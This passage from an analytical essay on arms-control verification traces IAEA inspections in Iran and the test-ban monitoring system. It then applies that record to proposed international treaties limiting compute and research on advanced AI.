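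Under Article 2, a state must describe its research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle and say where it takes place, even if the work uses no nuclear material. The Protocol defines this research and development as work "specifically related to any process or system development aspect of" enrichment, reactors, reprocessing and several other steps. The definition excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research", along with medical and agricultural uses of isotopes. The state must update its declaration every year and also give its general plans for the next ten years.

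A government must declare a project if it pays a university to spin an empty centrifuge rotor, but if a private company pays, the government need only make "every reasonable effort" to report it. It need not report a private company's research on reactors, because the rule on private work covers only enrichment, reprocessing and certain nuclear waste. A physicist's general theory of how gases behave in a spinning cylinder is exempt, but calculations to improve a particular centrifuge probably are not. The Control Council's law in Germany had required notice of some fundamental research too.

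The IAEA may not check these declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It can ask to visit a declared research site to resolve a question or inconsistency, but it must usually give at least 24 hours' notice and let the state explain first. Its inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and examine production and shipping records. The permitted activities do not include reading laboratory notebooks or conducting interviews. Sampling can detect microscopic specks of uranium years after an experiment, but it is of little use if the researchers did not handle any.

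Even so, the duty to declare can reveal undeclared work. After South Korea brought its Additional Protocol into force in 2004, it told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich a fifth of a gram of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent. It had earlier refused the agency's requests to visit its laser laboratories. The amount was far too small for a weapon, and South Korea was cooperative and wanted to clear its record. A government with a secret programme would be less likely to disclose such work.

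The Protocol also has a large gap. Its definition covers research on the fuel cycle, which produces the material for a bomb, but not research on designing the bomb itself.

### The chamber at Parchin

The IAEA concluded in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort on nuclear explosives until the end of 2003, and that some work had continued until 2009. The work had included computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device, but had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some technical skills.

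One of the most contested sites was Parchin, a military complex south-east of Tehran. In 2011 the IAEA reported that, according to member states, Iran had installed a large steel chamber there around 2000 for testing high explosives. Engineers use such tests to learn whether a shell of explosives can squeeze a metal core evenly, as a bomb requires, and they can substitute another metal for enriched uranium. The agency had visited Parchin twice in 2005 but had not entered the building said to house the chamber.

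The IAEA asked for access to the site early in 2012, and Iran refused. Over the next three years, satellite images showed crews demolishing structures, removing soil and laying asphalt. In September 2015, Iranian technicians took samples from the building under the IAEA's supervision, and the agency's director general went inside. The chamber was gone. The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to establish what had happened there. The agency said the demolition and building work had seriously weakened its ability to carry out verification at the site.

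Iran needed time and heavy machinery to clean up Parchin, and satellites recorded the activity. To remove the traces of a computer model, it would have had to erase or hide files.

### The 2015 deal's limits on research

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The agreement is best known for capping Iran's enriched uranium and working centrifuges, but it also limited two kinds of research.

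The limits on centrifuge research were meant to stop Iran from replacing its older IR-1 centrifuges with faster ones. Turning natural uranium into enough material for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units of "separative work", a measure of enrichment effort. An IR-1 does about one unit a year, so the 5,060 that the deal left running would have needed about a year. The newer IR-6 does perhaps six, so about 830 of them could produce the same amount in the same time, in a much smaller building.

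For ten years, Iran could test only four advanced types of centrifuge with uranium, in small numbers at Natanz, its main enrichment site, and could not accumulate the uranium they enriched. Its scientists could model new designs on computers, including at universities, but they needed approval from the Joint Commission, a committee of the parties to the deal, to build a prototype. The American negotiators of the ABM Treaty had drawn much the same line between calculations, which outsiders cannot observe, and hardware, which they can.

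The deal's limits on weapon design extended to the calculations themselves. In Section T of its first annex, Iran promised not to design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. Iran also gave up systems that set off explosives at many points at once, high-speed cameras and flash X-ray machines suitable for studying a bomb's implosion, and neutron sources driven by explosives.

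| Work | Rule | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Computer models of centrifuges | Allowed | No check needed |
| Prototypes of new centrifuges | Banned without approval | Production of rotors, which the IAEA monitored |
| Tests of advanced centrifuges with uranium | A few types, at Natanz | Machines, pipes and uranium |
| Computer models of nuclear explosive devices | Banned | Computer files and staff, if inspectors knew where to look |
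| Multi-point detonation systems, high-speed cameras and flash X-ray machines | Banned if suitable for a nuclear device, unless approved for other uses | Purchases, test sites and the equipment itself |
| Explosively driven neutron sources | Banned | Test sites and traces of special materials |

The centrifuge limits were fairly easy to verify. Inspectors could visit Natanz daily and knew how many rotors Iran was making. When Iran abandoned the research limits in September 2019, the IAEA soon reported which new machines the country was installing.

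Section T had no comparable system. Physicists can simulate an explosion on ordinary computers, and similar software is used in mining and conventional weapons research. An inspector who found such software would have to examine the code and the materials it simulates. Any laboratory in the country could hold a copy.

### The dispute of 2017

In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, said publicly that his agency's tools for verifying Section T were limited. Elsewhere in the deal, Iran had agreed to make declarations or give access, but he saw no such commitment in this section. Russia said the IAEA had no mandate to verify Section T. The American ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, replied that without inspections the deal was an empty promise.

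David Albright, an American analyst, and Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, wanted Iran to declare its relevant equipment and let inspectors visit the military sites where it might be used. Supporters of the deal answered that the IAEA could already request access to any suspicious site under the Additional Protocol. They feared that if inspectors visited military bases without specific evidence, they would find nothing and give Iran a grievance.

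Albright and Heinonen had the better case on equipment. If a state lists its high-speed cameras, an unlisted one is suspicious whatever its stated purpose. Their proposal would have helped much less with simulations. The reliance on the Additional Protocol was also questionable, because its access rules cover nuclear material and fuel-cycle activities, and a computer model involves neither. In November the IAEA began to list Section T among the commitments it was monitoring, but did not explain how.

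### The archive in Tehran

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages of documents and 183 compact discs. The material came from the weapons programme that Iran had halted in 2003. It included photographs of the explosives chamber at Parchin and plans for five warheads of about ten kilotons each. In notes from 2003, officials divided the work that would continue into open and secret parts, and worried that they had no innocent explanation for research on neutrons.

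The archive showed that the IAEA had underestimated the programme in 2015. Nearly all the papers were more than a decade old, so they did not show that Iran had broken the deal. But Iran had kept the designs, and the IAEA had not known where they were. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May, eight days after Israel announced the theft.

The documents also gave inspectors places to look. In 2019 and 2020 they took samples at undeclared sites and found uranium particles, some from work that had ended more than 15 years earlier. Iran never explained the particles to the IAEA's satisfaction. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that this lack of cooperation put Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

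### Access after the strikes

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes how inspectors then lost access. The agency withdrew them for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. A September agreement in Cairo set out how inspections could resume, and the IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had visited many of the facilities the attacks had not damaged. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the board adopted another resolution on Iran's programme. Inspections stopped once more when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

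Since then the inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September. They have not been to any of the bombed enrichment plants since June 2025. The IAEA estimates that just before the first attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that this material is still unaccounted for.

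On paper, the limits on Iran's research are now stricter than in 2015. When the 2015 deal broke down completely in September 2025, older Security Council resolutions that require Iran to suspend all enrichment work, including research, came back into effect. Iran, Russia and China dispute that the resolutions apply. In its June 2026 report, the IAEA said it could not tell whether Iran was complying. It had not seen the workshops that make and test centrifuges since February 2021, when Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

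Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA in June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the day Israel attacked. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Satellite images show regular traffic at the entrance to nearby tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but they cannot show what the vehicles are carrying.

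Governments have tried both negotiation and pressure. On 17 June 2026, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum, printed in Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. The two sides agreed, at a minimum, to dilute the enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, but left enrichment to a final deal. The 60 days for negotiating that deal ended on 17 August. On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes.

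Iran argues that it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens to bomb the same sites. The four Western governments behind the September resolution reply that no technical obstacle prevents a visit and that safeguards are a legal duty. Their legal argument is strong, but Iran has some reason to fear that an inspection report could help someone choose targets. On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in an interview reported on 6 December that Iran would negotiate if the Americans were sincere (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

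A new agreement could let inspectors count Iran's uranium and surviving centrifuges, but it could not erase what Iranian engineers have learned about enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* calls that knowledge irreversible, even if Iran dismantles every plant. To find evidence of secret work, the American government is offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran has complained to the IAEA about the offer.

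## 1996–2026: the comprehensive test ban and what its sensors cannot see

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions but not computer simulations of nuclear explosive devices, which the 2015 deal barred Iran from running. Under Article I, each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The ban covers underground tests, which the 1963 treaty left out, and it applies to explosions of any size, whereas the 1974 treaty banned only tests above 150 kilotons.

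Negotiations on the test ban began at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in January 1994. Hall (2026) recalls in *30 years later* that the talks came under strain when China and France announced that they needed a last series of tests. The Conference could adopt a treaty only by consensus, and India blocked adoption because the text set no date for nuclear disarmament. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

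### Why the treaty is not in force

The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. The negotiators wanted every state that might build a bomb to be bound, but the rule gave each of the 44 a veto. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified, according to Kommersant, but nine of the 44 were not among them. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

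The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Days earlier, Spring (1999) had argued against it in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, written for the Heritage Foundation. He argued that sensors would miss small underground tests, that the United States could not keep its warheads reliable without testing, and that Russia or China could veto any punishment in the Security Council. He also feared that governments would treat a lack of evidence of cheating as evidence of compliance.

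Most states have observed the ban anyway. A country that has already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty loses little by also giving up tests. The five nuclear powers in that treaty declared their own moratoria, and each has known that if it tested, its rivals probably would too. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1996. Since then only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea have openly tested. The CTBT does not explain all of this decline, because Soviet, British and American testing had stopped by 1992.

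### Four kinds of sensor

The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has been building the monitoring system since the 1990s without waiting for the treaty to take effect. The system uses four technologies and will have 337 facilities when complete, of which 307 had been certified by February 2026.

| Technology | Planned stations | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Detects and locates underground explosions |
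| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Detects explosions in or near the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Detects explosions in the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide | 80, with 16 laboratories | Shows whether an explosion was nuclear |

The network has 170 seismic stations, which happens to match the 160 to 170 land posts that William Penney proposed in 1958. Fifty of the stations send data to Vienna continuously, and the centre there can request recordings from the other 120.

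Sound carries so well in a deep layer of the ocean that 11 stations can cover all the world's seas. Some have underwater microphones, and others have seismometers on islands, which record the tremor when the sound reaches the shore. In November 2017 two of the stations picked up a sound from thousands of kilometres away, near the last known position of the Argentine submarine *San Juan*, and their data helped searchers find the wreck.

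Infrasound is sound too low in pitch for people to hear. Stations record it as tiny changes in air pressure, and 20 of them detected the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013.

These three methods can show that something exploded, but not that it was nuclear. For that, radionuclide stations draw air through filters and check for radioactive particles. An underground test traps most of its particles in melted rock, so half of the stations are also meant to measure xenon, a gas that can seep out through cracks. Nuclear reactors and medical isotope factories also release xenon, so analysts compare the proportions of several xenon isotopes, which differ by source. They also use weather records to work out where the air came from.

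The system can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). That is about 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and a tenth of the yield that Penney's network was designed to detect. The figure is a cautious one for the whole world. At a known test site, analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report by two Livermore experts, who thought that this comparison could reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less.

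### How an inspection would work

If the treaty were in force, any party could request an on-site inspection, based on data from the monitoring system or from its own national technical means. A council of 51 members would have four days to decide, and 30 would have to vote in favour. No state, including the one under suspicion, would have a veto. Inspectors would reach the country within six days of the request, because much of the evidence fades quickly.

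Up to 40 inspectors could search an area of at most 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 km across. They would fly over it looking for disturbed ground and set out seismometers to detect the small aftershocks of an explosion. They would also test the soil for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from a bomb strike calcium in the rock and has a half-life of 35 days. With the council's approval, they could drill for radioactive debris. The search could last 60 days, or up to 130 if extended. The host could use managed access to protect unrelated secrets.

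In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia. Floyd told Kommersant that one team played the inspectors and another the inspected state, and that the organisers had planted evidence for the inspectors to find. The host wanted the exercise to succeed, as hosts had in the biological trials of the 1990s.

### North Korea's six tests

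North Korea's tests are the only confirmed nuclear explosions the system has recorded since 1998. The table lists approximate magnitudes from the CTBTO. The third column is calculated using Khalturin and colleagues' relation between magnitude and yield at Semipalatinsk.

| Test | mb | Yield from the Semipalatinsk relation | Typical published estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 kilotons | Under 1 kiloton |
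| May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 kilotons | 2–5 kilotons |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 kilotons | 6–15 kilotons |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 kilotons | 6–15 kilotons |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 kilotons | 10–25 kilotons |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 kilotons | 140–250 kilotons |

Most published yield estimates are higher than the formula gives, partly because North Korea seems to have buried its bombs unusually deep for their size, which weakens the seismic waves. Nobody has calibrated the site with an explosion of known yield, so these estimates have the same weakness as the American estimates of Soviet tests in the 1980s.

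Seismic stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Even in 2006, when the network was far from complete, 22 stations recorded the smallest one. It was harder to prove that the explosions were nuclear. A station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test, but no station found any after the 2009 test. In 2013 a Japanese station detected xenon 55 days after the explosion, perhaps because workers had opened a tunnel. By then less than a thousandth of the xenon-133 was left, since half of it decays about every five days. The CTBTO found no conclusive traces from the three later tests.

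The sensors also revealed little about the weapons. In 2017, North Korea said it had exploded a hydrogen bomb. The yield made this plausible, but seismic waves could not show how the device worked.

### What counts as an explosion

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Early in the talks, the United States wanted to allow experiments that released as much energy as about 2 kg of TNT, and some other nuclear powers wanted higher limits. In August 1995 President Clinton accepted a ban with no threshold, now usually called the zero-yield standard. China's chief negotiator, Sha Zukang, endorsed the same principle in March 1996. Kimball (2026), in *The CTBT at 30*, quotes Sha's speech and the American government's reading that the treaty bans any test that produces "a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction".

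Whether a chain reaction sustains itself depends on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and each initial fission leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

fissions. At k = 0.9 the total is ten. If k is 1.1, each initial fission leads to about 13,800 in the hundredth generation alone, and the number keeps growing until the material flies apart. An experiment that stays below 1 is subcritical and legal, even if scientists use explosives to crush real plutonium. One that goes above 1 is supercritical and illegal.

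This line is precise in physics, but a distant observer cannot tell whether a test has crossed it. It takes more than 10¹⁷ fissions to release the energy of 1 kg of TNT, so the fissions in a slightly supercritical test, known as a hydronuclear test, can release less energy than the ordinary explosive around the plutonium. Seismometers would record much the same signal, if any, from tests on either side of the line.

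The United States once took advantage of this ambiguity itself. In 1960 and 1961, during the voluntary pause in testing, scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 hydronuclear experiments to learn whether an accident could set off certain warheads. The government did not count the experiments as nuclear tests because they released so little energy, but they would violate the zero-yield standard.

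The American government now accuses Russia of supercritical tests, which VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, equates with hydronuclear testing. Russia denies the accusation. A group of eminent persons convened by the CTBTO (2019) responded to earlier allegations of this kind by stressing that all signatories shared the zero-yield understanding. Their response settles what the rule is but doesn't establish whether anyone is breaking it. According to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026), the United States, Russia and China have long suspected one another of very small tests.

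How much such tests matter depends on what designers could learn from them. The next table draws on Liang's summary of a 2012 report by the American National Academies. A "boosted" weapon contains a little hydrogen gas, whose fusion releases extra neutrons and raises the yield. Most modern warheads rely on boosting.

| Yield | What a state might learn |
|---|---|
| Just above critical | Safety, some problems in design software, whether some unboosted designs work |
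| Under 100 tons | Safety, low-yield unboosted weapons |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Improved implosion designs, whether some untested or compact weapons work |

The monitoring network's 500-tonne threshold falls inside the most useful of these ranges. Kimball cites an earlier Academies study to argue that tests below ten tons have little or no value for new warheads, especially for states that have already conducted many tests. On that view, the tests the network is most likely to miss are also the least useful. The argument is weaker for explosions of a few hundred tons, particularly if a state muffles them.

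### Designing weapons without tests

In the 1990s the United States began a programme called stockpile stewardship to maintain its warheads without nuclear tests. The programme centres on software that simulates an explosion. The software divides a weapon into many small cells. For each tiny step in time, it calculates how the material in every cell moves, heats up and compresses, and how neutrons travel through it and split atoms. Scientists then check whether the software reproduces the results of old tests, of which the United States has more than 1,000 and China has 45.

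Laboratory experiments supply data that the old tests did not. At Los Alamos, a powerful X-ray machine photographs explosives crushing mock weapons that contain another heavy metal in place of plutonium. In tunnels under Nevada, scientists carry out subcritical experiments with plutonium itself. At Livermore, 192 lasers heat and compress a capsule of hydrogen fuel. In December 2022 the fuel released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, the first time such an experiment had produced more energy than the lasers delivered. Each facility reproduces one part of a nuclear explosion, and the software has to combine the parts.

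The laboratories judge their confidence in a weapon by comparing a margin, M, with an uncertainty, U. To take invented figures, suppose the fission trigger of a hydrogen bomb must yield at least 5 kilotons to set off the second stage. If the software predicts 7 kilotons, the margin is 2. If the prediction could be wrong by 1 kiloton, M/U is 2 and the weapon should work. Now suppose a designer proposes an unfamiliar trigger with the same predicted yield, but the old tests are a poorer guide to it and the prediction could be wrong by 3 kilotons. M/U falls to 0.67, and the trigger might fail. Better experiments can reduce U, but the designer can also keep it small by staying close to tested designs.

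Experts broadly agree that this works for existing weapons. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, reviewed research on ageing plutonium and concluded that it would last at least a century in most types of American warhead. Kimball notes that the weapons laboratories have reported every year that they see no technical need to test. He adds that the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees those laboratories, and the head of US Strategic Command have said the same since Trump's order. Spring's prediction that the arsenal could not be maintained without testing has not come true.

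There is more disagreement about new designs. In 2007 the government chose a design for a Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was supposed to need no test. JASON found that the laboratories still had work to do before they could certify it, and Congress soon stopped funding the project. Later American projects have kept to nuclear components based on tested designs. Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, considers this a serious drawback. He argues in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* that the end of testing in 1992 froze the performance of American weapons. But the experts in Losey (2025), *Experts*, say that if the United States tested again, other countries would follow and catch up on nuclear knowledge.

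In both arguments, simulation is only a partial substitute for testing. The ban has left weapons scientists free to learn much more about old designs, but it has made relying on a very different design risky. It probably restricts China more than the United States, because China has far fewer past tests to check its software against, and this also gives China a stronger motive to cheat.

### The alleged test at Lop Nur

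On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights, because the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, as Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

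The State Department gave a different account on 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired. DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that the president had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke their moratoria (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He repeated the charge that Russia had conducted supercritical tests. He also said that China had carried out nuclear explosions, including one on 22 June 2020, had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, and had used decoupling to weaken the seismic signals. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing.

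Floyd replied the same day that the monitoring system had detected no event on that date with the characteristics of a nuclear test. Eleven days later an American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and the magnitude as about 2.75. Floyd (2026) then confirmed that the system had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at that time. He said they were far below 500 tonnes, and that nobody could establish their cause with confidence from this data alone. His two statements are compatible, because the system can detect a signal that is too weak to identify.

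NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, also found the signal. The signal's P-waves were strong compared with its slower shear waves, which is typical of an explosion. But an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR seismologist Ben Dando told NPR (2026) that there was no strong conclusive evidence either way.

A rough calculation shows why the signal is hard to interpret. With the Semipalatinsk constants, which come from much larger explosions and may not fit Lop Nur well, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about five tons of TNT packed tightly in rock. According to Liang, the National Academies put the decoupling factor for hard rock at 20 to 40. If decoupling made the waves 20 to 40 times smaller, the yield would have been between about 290 and 740 tons. The American claim is therefore physically possible, but a small chemical explosion or an earthquake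 could also have produced the signal. Earthquakes become about ten times more common with each one-point drop in magnitude, so if there are 7,500 a year of magnitude 4 or above, there are more than 100,000 above 2.75.

The American government may have better evidence than the seismic record. DiNanno said the Chinese army tried to hide the tests because it knew they broke its commitments, which suggests another source, but he did not name one. As with German rearmament in 1933 and the SS-25 in the 1980s, other governments have to decide how far to trust the accusation without seeing the intelligence behind it.

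An inspection in the summer of 2020 might have settled the matter, but one inspection area could not have covered both of the positions that Floyd published, which are about 60 km apart. By the time DiNanno spoke, any argon-37 from an explosion would have decayed away, so inspectors would have had to find a cavity or drill for debris.

### Preparations and proposals

In March DiNanno said that he had not been in any discussions about atmospheric testing, which the 1963 treaty bans, and that officials were "still assessing" (Salem 2026, *State Department arms control head*). By August Yeaw was arguing that the suspected Chinese tests justified preparations for explosive testing (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). An NNSA planning document that Kimball cites sets the end of 2028 as the deadline for carrying out the president's order. The laboratories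 have said that a simple test to send a political signal would take six to ten months to prepare. A fully instrumented test could take up to three years, and a test of a new type of weapon up to five.

The government is also working to improve detection. On 30 September the NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to study the signals from decoupled explosions. It added tracer gases and recorded the blast with seismometers, infrasound sensors and air samplers (NNSA, 2026).

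Russia said in September that it was keeping its moratorium. In November its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said Russia would respond if others resumed testing, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported. By mid-November, no nuclear power had openly broken the moratorium.

Governments could narrow the dispute before the treaty takes effect. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments. The detectors would count neutrons, which multiply rapidly once a chain reaction sustains itself, so visitors could check compliance without learning the shape of the device. To detect larger explosions, Kimball proposes extra seismic stations on or near the old test sites. Both measures would move sensors closer to the experiments, but neither would reveal a test at a secret site.

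In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France called for talks on such measures. China had already said it had no interest in the broader strategic talks the Americans wanted, and Russia said the conditions for them were lacking, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), CNN reported in October that American and Chinese officials had nevertheless been discussing visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised first. The Chinese news site Guancha, also citing CNN, said the informal discussions had covered nuclear test sites too.

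## 2019–2026: applying the record to limits on AI research

A radiation detector beside an American or Chinese plutonium experiment would give foreign visitors better evidence than a distant seismometer, but the visitors would have to enter a weapons laboratory. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure the other side, but not so much that it could use what it learns in a war or an arms race. Nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements provide for no oversight, according to AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, and so avoid the problem.

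### Access that exposes secrets

Coe and Vaynman describe the problem with a mathematical model in which one state is tempted to arm in secret and another watches it. Without inspectors, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the yearly cost of a secret weapons effort, and λ is the chance that it succeeds within the year. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if the deal had collapsed. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, τ is the chance that it detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and δ discounts future payoffs.

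With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 100 for G, 2 for k and 10 for S, and no discount, the right-hand side is 8, and the deal holds only if the chance of detection is at least 78 per cent. If the secret effort is twice as likely to succeed each year, the right-hand side rises to 18. The left-hand side cannot exceed 10, so the deal would fail even if detection were certain. A cheap, quick and decisive project is therefore the hardest kind to restrain, and many people expect advanced AI to be all three.

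Inspectors can make violations easier to detect, but they may also weaken the government that hosts them. In Iraq, the office that hid Saddam's weapons work also protected him, so inspecting it could have helped people plotting against him. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. But Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces, partly because they would have shown how low its own stocks were. In the INF talks of the 1980s, American officials backed away from their proposal for "anytime anywhere" inspections once they considered Soviet visits to American factories.

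The theory has limits, because a government with something to hide will also claim that it has secrets to protect, as Soviet officials did at Biopreparat. The theory also doesn't explain the ABM Treaty dispute, in which the two governments disagreed more about what the treaty's words meant than about what had happened. Domestic politics also matters. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make agreements between rivals possible.

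### Telling military from civilian uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why states can limit some dual-use technologies and not others. It rates each technology by how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. The second measure matters because an inspector who examines a widely used technology may learn secrets about many other things.

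Long-range missiles eventually scored well on both scales. In the early 1960s they shared launch pads with space rockets, but later they went into silos. A uranium enrichment plant can serve civilian or military purposes, but nuclear sites are isolated, so a state can admit inspectors without exposing the rest of its armed forces. Warships are part of a huge industry but are easy to recognise. Modern biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons score badly on both scales, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

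They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies over 29 periods and judged that 23 of the 29 strongly supported it. They rated the cases themselves, which weakens the result. They also counted motor vehicles as strong support, although there may be no treaty on them only because nobody wanted one.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Military and civilian systems will look alike unless inspectors can read the code, and governments will refuse to show code that is also used in other weapons and products. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) also apply Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to AI, though they point out that states have sometimes overcome such obstacles.

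This argument applies only in part to a ban on dangerous AI research. If the ban covered both companies and armies, inspectors would have to tell prohibited research from permitted research rather than military work from civilian work, and that may be just as hard. Inspections would still put secrets at risk.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the earlier cases on the features that seem to have mattered most.

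| Case | Signature that is hard to avoid | Full-scale test needed | Clear definition | Cost of disclosure | How violations came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919–33 | Factories, but not design offices | Yes, but possible abroad | Yes, though the list left out rockets | High, but Germany had no choice | Press reports, attachés, documents |
| Germany, 1946–55 | Few for research | For weapons, not for research | Mostly | High, but Germany had no choice | Unclear; laboratories reported on themselves |
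| Test bans, 1963 and 1996 | Yes, except for tiny explosions | For very different designs | Yes | Low from a distance, high for inspections | Sensors detect larger tests; alleged tiny ones remain unproven |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Few before production | Only late in development | No; depends on purpose | High for companies and defence laboratories | Defectors, after an accident raised suspicion |
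| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Large radars and outdoor tests | Yes | Disputed for new technologies | Low; no inspectors | Satellites |
| 150-kiloton limit, 1974 | Yes, but yield was uncertain | Yes | Yes | Low until calibration | Accusations relied largely on a measurement error |
| Missile tests, 1979 and 1991 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but hard to measure in 1979 | Moderate, and mutual from 1991 | Radar and intercepted telemetry |
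| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Large plants, but not small laboratories | For missiles | Mostly | Very high for Saddam | Satellites, import records, documents, a defector |
| Iran, 2015 | Centrifuge plants, but not computer models | Not for early design work | Mostly | High, especially after the 2025 attacks | A stolen archive and uranium particles exposed older work |

When a weapon needed a large outdoor test, foreign governments could usually watch for it, but they depended on insiders, paperwork or accidents to learn about work that could stay indoors. The table cannot include violations that nobody discovered. Most of those were probably indoors, so the real record on laboratories is likely to be worse than the table shows.

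### What the proposals would restrict

The most detailed proposal for restricting AI research is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every kind of thinking, would lead to human extinction.

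Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Owners of AI chips would have to use monitored facilities for any group equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a model made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Better algorithms could still make AI more capable within these limits, so Article VIII also restricts four kinds of research:

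- better methods of training general-purpose AI
- methods of training AI at scattered sites or of evading the limits on computation
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A technical body would decide which of this restricted research to monitor and which to prohibit. The parties could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. Applied work, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted unless it advanced AI's general abilities.

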